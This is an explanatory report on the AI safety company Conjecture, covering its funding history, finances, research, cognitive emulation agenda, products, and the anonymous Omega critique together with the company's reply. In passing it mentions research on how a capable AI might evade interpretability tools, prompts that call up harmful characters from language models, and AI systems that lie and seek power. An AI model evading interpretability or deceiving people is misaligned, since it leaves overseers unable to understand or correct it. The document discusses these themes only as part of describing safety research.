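Leahy's statement that the Future Fund "did not exist back when we were starting out" is true of his early conversations with Friedman in 2021. But FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* invited applications until 21 March 2022, and the founders registered Conjecture on 9 March. The fund could buy shares as well as make grants, and it put $1 million into Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market start-up. Conjecture's founders could therefore have applied as a company.

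The argument about freedom is harder to assess because it depends on what happens after the first round. Founders can choose sympathetic investors only while more people want to invest than the company needs. Critics of Conjecture writing in June 2023 also doubted that it could stay away from the frontier of AI development. If one of its products succeeded, they argued, a competitor could copy it using a better model from a company like OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train an equally powerful model or pay a rival for access to one. Leahy had said in 2022 that the market had room for many companies, so they would hardly need to compete, but he was guessing, since he had not yet sold anything in that market.

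### Asking the philanthropists

According to the critics, Conjecture's team spent a month of 2022 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many alignment researchers were visiting, while it was "actively fundraising from EA funders". Three or four of its staff regularly worked from the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace popular with AI safety researchers, and about 11 came on the busiest day. Conjecture also held a party after an EA conference for a couple of hundred people, mostly alignment researchers.

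By then the Future Fund was testing an unusual system in which more than 100 people, whom it called regrantors, could give some of its money to projects they thought promising. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more at the lower end. The fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. This must have appealed to a founder who disliked the hurdles at older foundations.

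Conjecture's leaders said that in August 2022 the company discussed its plans with about 15 regrantors and the Future Fund's team in a private Slack channel. They brought this up in June 2023, when they accused the critics of using confidential material. They described the discussion as a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had gone through, and offered to publish it if the other participants agreed. Neither they nor the critics said how much money Conjecture had asked for.

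Approaching regrantors made sense because they had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI awards by mid-June. Persuading them to provide $10 million would still have been difficult. Fifteen regrantors with $500,000 each could have provided only $7.5 million, even if they had given their entire budgets to one company. The largest AI award by a regrantor that the fund described was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models.

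The critics wrote that Conjecture had also tried to raise a Series B from "EA-aligned investors" so that it could become an alignment research organization. They said this round "largely failed" and that the company then focused more on venture capital. They also said the money EA funders did provide was much less than Conjecture had initially requested. "Series B" may be a loose term, because the only earlier rounds publicly listed are seed rounds. It is also unclear whether the August discussions were part of this round or a separate request for grants.

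Conjecture's leaders have not publicly confirmed that they attempted a Series B or that it failed, but they have confirmed much of the surrounding story. On 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published a retrospective on the company's first eight months. They wrote that they had given priority to "canonical alignment funders", which took much longer than they expected and used up senior staff's time. For a few months, the team also put too much effort into making its research easy for funders to understand, which slowed the research. They thought they should have started on products earlier and tried harder to raise venture capital.

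This fits the critics' account reasonably well. The founders asked EA funders for money, were disappointed by the result, and decided to rely more on investors and products. It also complicates Leahy's earlier complaint about the conditions attached to funding, because Conjecture changed how it did research to please funders who, as far as anyone has disclosed, never paid for that research.

### What FTX's collapse changed

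FTX's collapse in November 2022 ended the Future Fund, because Bankman-Fried had provided most of the money for the foundation that ran it. The fund's staff announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022) that they could no longer process grants.

The loss was large. In its first few months, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its causes, and it expected to make another $25 million in grants soon. It had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors to use by early autumn. Some organizations had been promised money that would now never arrive. Open Philanthropy invited those working in its own areas to apply for help, but warned them that it expected to become more selective.

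Open Philanthropy had less to spend too. Most of its money came from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's owner, Meta, had fallen steeply. In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, which aims to protect humanity's long-run future and includes AI safety. It honored existing promises and still considered urgent requests. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote at the time that it would have to fund a lower percentage of proposals because there were now more of them, its spending had been growing and Meta's shares had dropped. At the end of January, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that the pause was over.

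The dates suggest that FTX's collapse did not cause Conjecture's fundraising to fail. By mid-June 2022, FTX-funded regrantors had spent only about $31 million of the $100 million or more available to them, and over half of them had made no grants at all. Unless they spent much faster that summer, tens of millions of dollars were still available when they talked to Conjecture in August, three months before FTX failed. Conjecture's leaders wrote in their retrospective that alignment funding was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", presumably a reference to FTX.

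The collapse made it much harder to try again. A team that had failed to win over the regrantors in August could not return the following year with better results, because there were no longer any regrantors. Open Philanthropy was still making grants, but it had more applicants and a higher bar. The critics thought Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023 mainly because it couldn't raise enough money for its plans.

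### The grants Conjecture did receive

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, recommended four grants to Conjecture, worth about $1.15 million in total. Its database gives the dates of the first two. A page on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, describes the fourth grant as following support in May 2023, so the third can be dated to that month.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
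|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $457,380 | Office space and operations for a London extension of MATS |
| April 2023 | $245,000 | A London extension for the third group of MATS participants |
| May 2023 | $223,569 | ARENA, a course for alignment engineers |
| After May 2023 | $223,134 | A four-week course on AI security for 20 people |

All four grants were for education. Open Philanthropy's page for the October 2022 grant covers only the London extension of MATS, and its page for the April 2023 grant describes a continuation of the same arrangement. Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture to host the ARENA course and also gave AI Safety Support $146,165 for it, which is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was choosing to fund ARENA rather than Conjecture itself.

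Conjecture probably still benefited from being the programs' fiscal sponsor. Talented newcomers got to know the company and could later apply for jobs there, and the critics worried that the arrangement made Conjecture look more respectable to people who didn't know its history. A fiscal sponsor may also keep a small fee, although none of the grant pages mentions one. But Conjecture could not have spent the grant money on its own interpretability research or on a new language model without breaking the terms of the grants.

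These grants also came to only about 4% to 6% of what investors provided, if investors put in $20 million to $30 million by the end of 2023, as the company's accounts suggest. Conjecture may have received other charitable money without announcing it. In their retrospective, its leaders thanked funders for "the support that we have received so far" without naming them.

### Why the grantmakers held back

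No grantmaker has publicly explained a decision to refuse Conjecture. Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turns down the great majority of proposals, and its staff have warned against guessing its reasons from a refusal. The available explanations come from the company and from its critics, who may not have had direct knowledge of the decisions.

The best evidence is probably what Leahy wrote in launch week, before he had any failed fundraising to explain. He said he had discussed the project for almost a year with alignment researchers, people in effective altruism and funding organizations. Many were positive at first, especially about the interpretability research, but some had raised concerns about "organizational alignment", the decision to be for-profit, the choice of research and the founders' history with EleutherAI. Leahy said the founders had tried their best to address these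 concerns. He also thought the community's approval was a useful signal but not decisive, because a team that only did what everyone agreed on would add nothing new.

By June 2023 the critics opposed giving Conjecture more money because it had little research to show for the first $10 million. The company's leaders had already written in their retrospective that most of their efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". But the leaders were applying a standard they thought few research groups would meet, while the critics thought the work fell short of an ordinary academic workshop paper.

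One commenter on the critique objected that Conjecture was making many risky bets in the hope that one would succeed, so funders should expect weak early results. Another replied that funders can't support everyone who claims to be making risky bets, and need some reason to think a particular team will succeed. The critics agreed with the second commenter, and said that $10 million and a staff of 20 was a lot to spend on speculation. They preferred to back researchers with earlier successes, such as Paul Christiano. Conjecture had no such record in alignment when it started, and its founders had said they needed the money quickly to build one.

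The critics also objected to how the founders governed the company. In April 2022 Leahy told a reader that Conjecture had only one board seat, which he held, and that he would have three votes if the board ever grew. This protected the company's research from its investors but gave no safeguard to a philanthropist worried about the founders themselves. The critics wanted future EA funding to depend on stronger outside oversight. They suggested that an independent board take over the voting shares if, for example, investment passed a certain level or AGI seemed imminent.

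The third objection was about trust. The critics alleged, citing unnamed sources, that Conjecture had described itself to venture capitalists as much more focused on products than it did to EA funders. The first commenter had heard differently from current and former staff, who said Leahy was direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. We can't settle this without seeing the pitches. A funder who had heard the allegation might have hesitated even without believing it.

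A conflict of interest is another possible reason, though nobody appears to have raised it publicly. Bankman-Fried owned part of Conjecture and provided most of the Future Fund's money, so a large grant from the fund could have increased the value of his shares. The fund's staff checked for such conflicts. The conflict would not have stopped Open Philanthropy or other funders from paying for Conjecture's research.

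### Did the founders' pessimism count for or against them?

No funder is on record citing the founders' expectations of catastrophe as a reason to support or refuse them. The critics did not list pessimism among their reasons for opposing more funding either. They did see a reasonable risk that Conjecture's outreach to politicians and journalists was "alarmist" and would make people take the danger less seriously. But this was a complaint about how Leahy communicated, and elsewhere in the same post they welcomed his efforts to make the public more aware of AI risk.

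The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy paid for AI safety work because they already thought advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most other applicants presumably agreed, so sharing that view would not have made Conjecture stand out. Conjecture put the probability of catastrophe higher than most, but nobody has described a grantmaker comparing applicants' probabilities.

Conjecture's leaders suspected that their opinions had hurt them indirectly. They had criticized EA funders for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, which they accused of racing to build superintelligence, and in June 2023 they argued that this disagreement was turning into attacks on their reputation. Their critics denied this and said that many people in effective altruism had similar concerns about those companies. Even if Conjecture's leaders were right about 2023, they offered no evidence that the disagreement had affected the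 regrantors in August 2022.

Leahy's beliefs influenced where he looked for money. He told a reader who had asked about EA funding that the founders "may well have gone another route" if they had expected AGI later and investors had set more conditions. Because he expected AGI soon, he placed more value on speed, and investors were faster. He would have had this reason to choose investors whether or not they shared his fears.

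## What did Conjecture do with the money?

Judging by its balance sheet, Conjecture lost about £12 million in its first 22 months. The money paid for a team of up to about 25 people, computing, and several lines of research that the company had mostly dropped by mid-2023. Its accounts don't show how much went to each. Small British companies can leave revenue and profit out of their published accounts, and Endole lists Conjecture's revenue as unreported.

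### Staff and losses

Conjecture started with three founders and five employees, according to *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Conjecture, 2022). Most of the later staff joined during 2022. In *2 Years* (2024), Leahy mentioned that the company had both hired and fired people.

| When | Staff | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 4 | Anonymous critics |
| March 2022 | 8 | Conjecture |
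| 2023 | 25 | Annual accounts |
| June 2023 | At least 22 | Anonymous critics, using LinkedIn |
| February 2024 | 20 | Leahy |
| 2024 | 21 | Annual accounts |

British accounts normally give the average number of employees over the year, so these figures are compatible. The team stopped growing in 2023 and then shrank a little.

At the end of 2023 Conjecture owed £12.2 million more than it owned. A company that starts with nothing normally gets into that position by losing money, so Conjecture had probably lost at least that much, or about £550,000 a month. The true figure would be higher if shareholders had also paid cash for their shares, and lower if the accountants had raised the recorded value of the debt, as they sometimes do when debt can turn into shares.

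Conjecture's net assets rose by £16.16 million in 2024, but only because £20.76 million of debt disappeared from its accounts that year. Without that change, they would have fallen by £4.6 million. This suggests a loss of roughly £380,000 a month, or about £220,000 per employee over the year, including computing and rent as well as pay. The smaller team explains some of the improvement, and the first business customers may too.

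At that rate, the company's remaining cash would have run out in the summer of 2025, but Leahy did not announce the end of the project until March 2026. Conjecture must have cut its costs, earned more or found new money. Its accounts for 2025, due by the end of September 2026, should help show which.

Conjecture spent some of its early money on research equipment. A small engineering team built systems for running and experimenting on large language models, and Conjecture thought these systems were comparable to those at many large industry labs. Leahy also recalled training language models, running and breaking supercomputers, and hosting an international conference in Japan.

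### The 2022 research

The best-known result was a long post called "Simulators", which two researchers published in September 2022 under the shared pseudonym janus. It offered a way of thinking about language models, not an experiment. A model like GPT-3 learns to continue text written by a huge variety of people. Representing how a writer thinks helps the model predict what comes next, whether the writer is a physicist preparing a lecture or a swindler composing an email. Janus therefore described the model as a simulator that can produce many characters, or "simulacra", depending on the prompt.

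The characters can have goals even if the simulator has none, just as people have goals although the laws of physics have none. If this is right, asking what a language model wants may be the wrong question, and a prompt could call up a harmful character from a model that usually seems harmless. The post also suggested that a powerful enough model playing a superintelligent AI would actually be superintelligent, but it offered no evidence for this.

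"Simulators" was popular, but Conjecture admitted that researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models did not find it helpful. The company thought it had spent too many months on a single post. A follow-up blamed training on human ratings for models giving nearly the same answer every time. It later needed a correction, because the OpenAI model it discussed had not been trained that way.

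Conjecture's interpretability team worked on a different problem. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it makes a network much harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one thing.

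The "polytope lens" was an attempt to find a better unit than the neuron for analyzing neural networks. In a common kind of network, each neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. The network inputs that produce the same combination of on and off neurons make up a flat-sided region called a polytope. Within that region, the whole network performs one linear calculation, so researchers can describe its behavior exactly.

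Black and colleagues found less mixing of unrelated concepts in polytopes than in neurons. But a network with a thousand neurons could have more polytopes than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can examine them one at a time. Conjecture concluded that the work offered no clear way to interpret networks better, and rated its practical usefulness at the time as "negligible".

Sparse autoencoders turned out to matter much more. Suppose a layer of a language model has 500 neurons but has to represent 5,000 concepts. It can't give each concept its own neuron. But only a few concepts come up in any one sentence, so the model can represent each as a pattern across many neurons without much confusion. Researchers call this superposition, and it may be why so many neurons seem to represent several concepts.

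A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo this. It turns the layer's 500 numbers into a list of perhaps 5,000, and is trained to rebuild the original 500 from that list. Training also penalizes it for using many entries at once, so it learns to leave most of them at zero. If this works, each entry corresponds to one readable feature, which a person can identify from the passages of text that switch it on.

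In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture posted an interim report on the method. They tested it mainly on artificial data whose correct features they already knew, and it recovered those features. Their results on a small language model were less clear. Conjecture had also posted work on breaking a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, into their most important directions. Many of these directions matched recognizable topics.

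Both posts came out of short projects, one of which took three people perhaps two weeks. A commenter defending Conjecture in June 2023 knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of the posts. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a small model later that year, and in 2024 found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4. Enthusiasm then cooled somewhat, and in 2025 a Google DeepMind team gave the method lower priority after simpler techniques did better at detecting harmful requests.

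It is hard to say how much of this growth came from Conjecture. Neuroscientists had used the underlying idea, sparse coding, since the 1990s, and in September 2022 Anthropic researchers had suggested looking for such features. One former Conjecture researcher wrote in early 2026 that they had helped "start the SAE boom", which is plausible, though it is a participant's opinion. The sparse-autoencoder report was probably the most influential research that Conjecture's investors paid for. They had no obvious way to profit from it, since anyone could use the method and the larger companies soon did.

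### Secrecy and an incubator

Conjecture adopted its infohazard policy in its first few months and published it in July 2022. The policy covered information that might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. It classified projects as secret, private or public, and employees working on one secret project might not know that another existed. Leahy was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to everything.

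The policy bound every employee, but critics understood that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. The policy also made it harder for staff to judge whether the company was doing more good than harm overall, because only Leahy could see all of the work. Any policy of this kind has this problem, because telling more people about a secret gives more of them a chance to object but also makes it more likely to leak.

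Conjecture had hoped that other organizations would adopt similar rules. By November 2022 many had expressed support, but none had publicly committed to doing so, and Conjecture knew of only one that had committed privately. The policy may have kept Conjecture's own ideas from spreading, but the companies its founders were most worried about went on releasing more powerful models.

Five people joined the first group of Refine, the incubator that Shimi ran, and wrote about their progress online. Most said they had mainly benefited from getting to know the field and understanding why alignment was hard. Conjecture judged that Refine had worked better as an introduction to the field than as a source of new research, and had failed to generate "radically different research agendas". The company decided not to run it again in the foreseeable future, and Shimi moved on to other projects.

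### What the company thought had gone wrong

Conjecture set a very high standard in its November 2022 retrospective. It wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", and it had none. It credited the team that studied how alignment research should be done with asking questions that few others did, but said the team's work had mostly pointed at the hard problem without solving it. It described a post on how a capable AI might evade future interpretability tools in similar terms.

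They also thought the company had worked too slowly. Teams had spent months on single projects and polished them for too long, both to impress funders and to avoid embarrassment. The interpretability team had since switched to short experiments and, by the company's account, had learned more in two months than in the previous six. Conjecture promised to publish faster, even if the results were "sometimes even stupid". The sparse-autoencoder report came out three weeks later, which suggests that the change had helped somewhat.

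Leahy and his co-authors posted the retrospective on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. Ben Pace, a reader, replied that he appreciated that they had separated work they liked from actual progress on alignment. Companies looking for investors don't often publish a list like this. Publishing it was less risky for Conjecture because its investors could not outvote the founders and its next product did not depend on any of the research it was criticizing.

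### How cognitive emulation was supposed to work

Leahy dates the first ideas for cognitive emulation, or CoEm, to the late summer of 2022. He and Alfour published a proposal in February 2023, and a year later Leahy wrote that Conjecture was "all in" on it.

AI companies usually improve a language model by training a larger one on more data and then finding out what it can do. With cognitive emulation (CoEm), developers would first decide what the system should do, and then build it out of small parts whose abilities they knew. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* describes a system that solves tasks using the same reasoning processes as people. The company originally proposed AI that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", as quoted in the explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*. An ordinary chess program may examine millions of positions, and even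 a grandmaster can struggle to see why it chose a move. A CoEm would notice a weak pawn, plan an attack on it and consider the likely replies, so another player could follow and dispute its reasons.

Leahy said in general terms that Conjecture would break a task into basic building blocks, use specially trained language models and ordinary software to carry out each block, and combine the blocks to perform harder tasks. In an invented example, a company wants to automate the payment of invoices. One block reads the supplier's name and the amount, another finds the matching order, and a third compares the two. A fourth prepares the payment if they match and sends the invoice to an employee if they don't. A language model might do the reading, but simple code can do the comparison. The system is bounded because no block can act outside its own step, and the model that reads the invoice has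 no access to the bank account.

This only works if each block is extremely reliable. If each step has a 99% chance of success and errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task only 37%. Leahy wrote that Conjecture's blocks would work with "perfect accuracy", and that a CoEm able to do a task once could repeat it any number of times without fault. His essay gives no test results to support this. Ordinary software can come close to that standard, but language models make mistakes, and Leahy did not explain how training would remove them entirely.

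*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) is the fullest later account. According to the paper, developers could read the program before it ran, watch it run and pause it if necessary, or examine a record of its steps afterward. For the invoices, an accountant could see in the record that the reading step had mistaken £1,000 for £10,000, and a programmer could fix only that step, whereas nobody would know where to look for the mistake in a single large model.

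One of their inspirations was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 played by writing short programs called skills, saving the ones that worked and reusing them in later skills. People can read these programs, so they can see what the system has learned. But Leahy and Alfour noticed that the collection became messy. Sensible skills for making a chest or mining coal gave way to near-duplicates, including a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. If there were thousands of these, people could still read each program but would have no realistic way to make sense of the whole library.

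Any block containing a language model is still opaque, which is a harder problem. The invoice system's users can see what its reading step produced, but not how the model produced it. Leahy and Alfour hoped to solve this by teaching a model one piece of knowledge at a time, checking what the model had learned, and undoing any lesson that had unwanted effects. Ideally they would start with an "empty language model", which would contain general patterns but no facts. They considered this too expensive to build, so Conjecture worked on adjusting existing models. They reported "significant progress" without giving any results.

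Human-like reasoning would not be enough to make a system safe, either. People lie and seek power, and a system that reasoned the same way but thousands of times faster might be able to do both very effectively. A CoEm's safety would depend mostly on its limits, and the proposal needed to explain how those limits would hold as developers connected more blocks.

CoEm was the last of the roadmap's five phases. Leahy and Alfour said that Conjecture had already done a fair amount of work on it, but left their account of what human cognition is, and how to reproduce it, for "another day". Readers had been asking for details since early 2023. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists a post of questions about the proposal by two users, and in June 2023 critics said the company was withholding parts of the plan under its infohazard policy. The secrecy may have been justified, but it meant that outsiders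 could not tell whether Conjecture had a method it considered too dangerous to share or had not yet found one.

### From transcription to software for developers

In November 2022 Conjecture was building a product team under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. It planned to make many quick demonstrations, test them on outside users and develop the ones people liked. The company repeated its promise not to train models more powerful than the best existing ones for the sake of a product.

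Conjecture followed in early 2023 with Verbalize, a speech-to-text service it sold to individual users by subscription. The critics found Verbalize easy to use but no more powerful than Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI gives away. They did not think it had succeeded commercially, though it had been on sale for only a few months. They estimated that by June about a third of Conjecture's staff were working on products.

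A year after Verbalize, Conjecture had turned to business customers. Leahy said it was working with its first enterprise customers, whom he did not name, and was looking for a few more that needed very reliable AI. Conjecture described an Applications Team that turned research into tools and helped businesses use them. An undated Conjecture product page offers "bespoke solutions" for selected partners. Custom work can bring in money early, but it tends to grow more slowly than the subscription products Leahy had planned in 2022, because each new customer takes up more of the staff's time.

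In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour invited developers to try Tactics, an online platform for building AI applications. It handled databases, user accounts and other routine work. A developer could create a working service with one line of code, such as the roadmap's example, which prompts a language model to name a random fluffy mammal.

Tactics included CTAC, a programming language Conjecture had designed to combine ordinary code with instructions to language models. One of its inspirations was Ltac, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Ltac has a command that tries a step and undoes its effects if it fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, such as one that would pause a program when its recent steps looked wrong until a person checked them. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an "early proof of concept" and said it was far from complete.

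These are the most concrete products of the CoEm program that the company described. They show that Conjecture could build usable tools for developers, but a program that runs in CTAC doesn't necessarily reason like a person. Tactics also let users switch between companies' language models. Conjecture had described building its own "state of the art" models as the foundation for CoEm, but Tactics customers could use a larger competitor's model instead. This made the promise not to push the frontier easier to keep, since Conjecture no longer needed the best model to have something to sell.

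### Did the need for revenue change the research?

Conjecture raised less than it wanted from philanthropists in 2022, started a product team that autumn and proposed CoEm in February 2023. The two researchers behind janus left in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change of direction, and at least one helped to found Apollo Research, another AI safety organization. By February 2024, Leahy was describing CoEm as what businesses wanted to buy.

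But if Leahy's dates are right, the first ideas for CoEm came before the product team. Verbalize, the company's first product, also had little to do with CoEm. If Conjecture had been choosing its research to suit customers in early 2023, it would more likely have studied speech. The company had another reason to change direction, because its leaders had just concluded that eight months of research had produced nothing they could use.

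The departures could have more than one explanation. The interpretability researchers might well have left because Conjecture had stopped prioritizing interpretability, whether or not money was behind that decision. Some may have wanted to start something of their own. The janus researchers left before Conjecture published the CoEm proposal, although they may have known about it. Black left the board in December 2023, and the company's filings give no reason.

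There is better evidence that a shortage of money narrowed the research. In November 2022 Conjecture wrote that it still believed in making many different research bets, but that with limited funding it made more sense to concentrate on one agenda, which at that point still included interpretability. This explanation, which the company gave at the time, concerns how much money it had rather than pressure from investors or customers to work on something profitable.

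Commercial needs probably had more influence later, when the company chose which parts of CoEm to work on first. The roadmap began with Tactics, which developers could use immediately. Leahy and Alfour gave a research reason for this, saying that poor tools had repeatedly slowed their staff down more than a lack of ideas had. Both reasons could be true. They said openly that Conjecture could not afford to build the empty language model, the part of the plan that might have shown what a model knew and where it had learned it. They asked anyone willing to pay for one to get in touch.

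## What did critics say about Conjecture's funding model and conduct, and how did it answer?

In June 2023, anonymous critics calling themselves Omega opposed more funding for Conjecture. Their main worry about its finances was that needing investors would lead the company to do what investors would pay for, which in AI can mean building more powerful models. Conjecture declined to answer them line by line and said they were worrying about the wrong companies. Three years later, Omega looks mostly right about Conjecture's products but wrong about its models.

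### Who wrote the critique, and what it was based on

Omega was two people. One claimed more than four years' experience as a technical AI safety researcher, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism (EA) community. Their post, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), was the second in a series on well-funded safety organizations, after one on Redwood Research, an alignment group with a similar budget. They thought signing it would be professionally unwise, and they warned readers that they might be biased or have something to gain. Omega said that newcomers to the field tended to choose employers by their prominence, because most criticism of these organizations stayed in private conversations that junior people never heard.

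Omega said that more than 90% of its post came from public information and its own views. It had formed those views partly in conversations with Conjecture's staff and other researchers, so readers can't check all of that material. The rest of the post includes some of the most damaging charges. Unnamed sources told Omega that Conjecture described itself differently to different funders, that it exaggerated its standing in the field when it talked to government, and that its policy work was losing goodwill among policymakers. When a LessWrong reader asked what the charge about its standing meant, Omega replied that senior researchers did not consider Conjecture a top alignment organization. That reply gives an opinion about Conjecture's reputation but doesn't show what the company told any official.

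Omega admitted that Conjecture would find it hard to rebut accusations that lacked details. A few days after publishing, Omega added a note encouraging readers to ask around and draw their own conclusions.

### The argument about money

The founders had said that a for-profit company could raise money quickly and still be free to pursue alignment research. Omega doubted that it could do both for long. Investors want to see impressive results before investing more, and to Omega's knowledge many of Conjecture's backers had little interest in alignment, so the company would need to show them a path to profit.

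Omega's example of such a backer was Nat Friedman, who had expressed skepticism about AI safety on Twitter. Friedman also strongly advocated open-source software, an odd fit with Conjecture's policy of keeping its research private by default. He had sponsored EleutherAI, so he may have been backing engineers whose work he already liked.

Omega next argued that a profitable AI product could do harm even if it used only existing models. If Conjecture showed that language models could make money, investors might put more into all the companies developing them, including those building the most powerful systems. If Conjecture failed to find a product, Omega thought the company might well decide that its models were too weak and start training larger ones. Either way, Conjecture would add to race dynamics, meaning competition that pushes AI developers to move faster and take less care.

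Omega thought something similar had already happened at EleutherAI. CoreWeave gave the group computing power and later used EleutherAI's models to sell a service called GooseAI. Omega guessed that EleutherAI had produced little safety research partly because it wanted to please sponsors who were mainly interested in powerful models. Omega thought Leahy was repeating the strategy at Conjecture by growing first, with money from people who had other priorities.

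The founders' voting control was little protection against this kind of pressure, because investors can simply decline to invest again.

The claim about drawing money into the field is weaker. ChatGPT already had 100 million users in 2023, so a transcription service from a company of about 20 people was unlikely to change anyone's mind about whether language models could be profitable. One reader also questioned whether more competition necessarily speeds up AI. The reader argued that training the best models is so expensive that more companies might mean too little money for each, and that investors might put in less if no company looked likely to win a monopoly. The reader did not know which effect was larger, and Omega had offered no evidence either way. Omega did say that Conjecture contributed far less to race dynamics than OpenAI or Anthropic.

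### The proposed remedy

Omega recommended what it called "springing governance". Conjecture would add a rule to its corporate charter that transferred its voting shares to a board of outside advisers after a certain event, such as the company's valuation or total investment passing a set level, or signs that AGI was imminent. The founders would choose the advisers in advance and keep their financial stake.

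Suppose the founders own two-thirds of the shares and the trigger is a valuation of $100 million. Until then, they run the company as before. If a new funding round values it at $120 million, the outside board takes over the votes and can replace the chief executive or stop a training run. If someone bought the company, the founders would still receive two-thirds of the proceeds, minus any dilution from the new investors' shares.

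Omega was comparing Conjecture with OpenAI. At the time, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, a "capped-profit" company that limited how much its investors could earn. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which can weigh a social purpose against profit, and it reportedly also had a committee of outsiders who could change its board. Omega knew too little about Anthropic's structure to rank it against OpenAI's, but thought both were better than Conjecture's, which it understood to be that of an ordinary start-up.

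One reader called the comparison with OpenAI "absurd", saying that OpenAI might turn out to be the most destructive organization yet and pointing out that its charter had not stopped it from creating a for-profit arm. The reader added that Conjecture at least had an infohazard policy. Omega replied that the policy had no legal force. Omega also said it worried about OpenAI and Anthropic despite their structures, so it worried more about a company with no such structure.

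Skeptical readers soon had better evidence. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but employees could threaten to leave and investors could threaten to withhold money. An outside board at Conjecture might have faced the same problem.

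The choice of trigger would also have mattered. A valuation is easy to observe, but a struggling company might never reach the threshold, and Omega expected a struggling company to be the one tempted to train larger models. "Signs that AGI is imminent" would cover that case, but someone would have to decide what counted as a sign, and Leahy already thought there was a 30% chance of AGI within four or five years. The remedy better suited Omega's other concern, how much power the founders had. It would have done little about a shortage of money, since outside advisers would still have had to pay the staff.

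Conjecture does not appear to have adopted anything like it, and control of the company later passed largely to Leahy.

### Research quality, hiring and EleutherAI

Most of the critique was about other things, including the quality of Conjecture's research. Omega thought Conjecture's published research, even taken together, fell short of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind of academic publication. The first version of the post was slightly kinder, saying the research would "at best" reach that level. Omega complained that Conjecture's posts left their assumptions unclear and appeared to cherry-pick evidence. It preferred Redwood's work, although it had criticized Redwood too. Omega also found many of Conjecture's posts hard to follow, although Conjecture's leaders had said in their retrospective that they spent too long polishing their posts.

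A LessWrong commenter said that Omega had misread "Simulators" and that the post never claimed a model playing a superintelligent AI would simply be superintelligent.

Omega argued that start-ups should stay small until they have found something that works, because a large team is harder to redirect and people become attached to their own projects. It thought this applied even more to alignment research, where finding out whether an idea is any good can take much longer than finding out whether customers want a product. It advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff and to consider shrinking. Some LessWrong readers disagreed. One thought that training models close to the state of the art required a lot of engineers, and another thought that Conjecture needed more staff and more money to have a decent chance.

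Omega also held Leahy partly responsible for the rise of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had raised about $100 million, and its founder, Emad Mostaque, had recruited much of the first team from EleutherAI's chat server. Omega said that several people in AI safety had privately warned Leahy that an open-source collective would be hard to control. It accepted that EleutherAI's models had enabled some useful safety research.

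### What Leahy allegedly told investors

The most serious allegation about funding was that Conjecture had misled people about its priorities. The specific evidence in the post is the recollection of one unnamed researcher, whom Omega described as experienced and technical. The researcher remembered Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, whereas its predominant focus was AI safety.

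Omega later said that multiple sources supported the allegation, and that each had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders in the negotiations, but it did not name them. Another critic repeated the charge in the comments and said that this was no way to run a business, but did not mention any separate evidence. A current Conjecture employee and a former one replied to that critic, but neither discussed what the company had told investors. The current employee had asked six colleagues, who all said they enjoyed the job and had grown in it.

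In the discussion that followed, Omega narrowed its allegation to say that the pitch gave investors the impression that Conjecture was mainly developing products. It did not claim that Leahy had hidden his concern about catastrophe, which he often discussed in public. In their launch announcement, the founders said they wanted commercial income to pay for alignment research. Investors who read it would have known that safety was a large part of the plan, although they might still have misjudged how large.

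Founders often emphasize different parts of a plan to different audiences, which is misleading only if it leaves an audience with a false belief that matters to its decision. Outsiders who haven't seen the pitches can't tell whether they misled anyone. If the unnamed researcher remembered correctly, Leahy expected products to appeal to investors more than warnings would, which would count against the idea that alarm about AI attracts investment.

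### Conjecture's reply

Omega sent Conjecture a draft before publication and included the company's full reply below the post. In the reply, signed "Conjecture C-Suite", Conjecture's leaders called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They said it contained inaccuracies and criticized strategies they had already abandoned. They also said they could not respond properly because it relied on private conversations whose details Omega had obscured, and they objected that it included nothing good about Leahy.

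They were most surprised by the apparent source of the material. They believed that most of it drew on the confidential Slack channel where they had discussed their plans with FTX regrantors in August 2022. If so, either someone had leaked the discussions or one of Omega's authors had taken part in them, and either would have broken a promise of confidentiality. They added that their openness in that channel had led people to accuse them of not being open.

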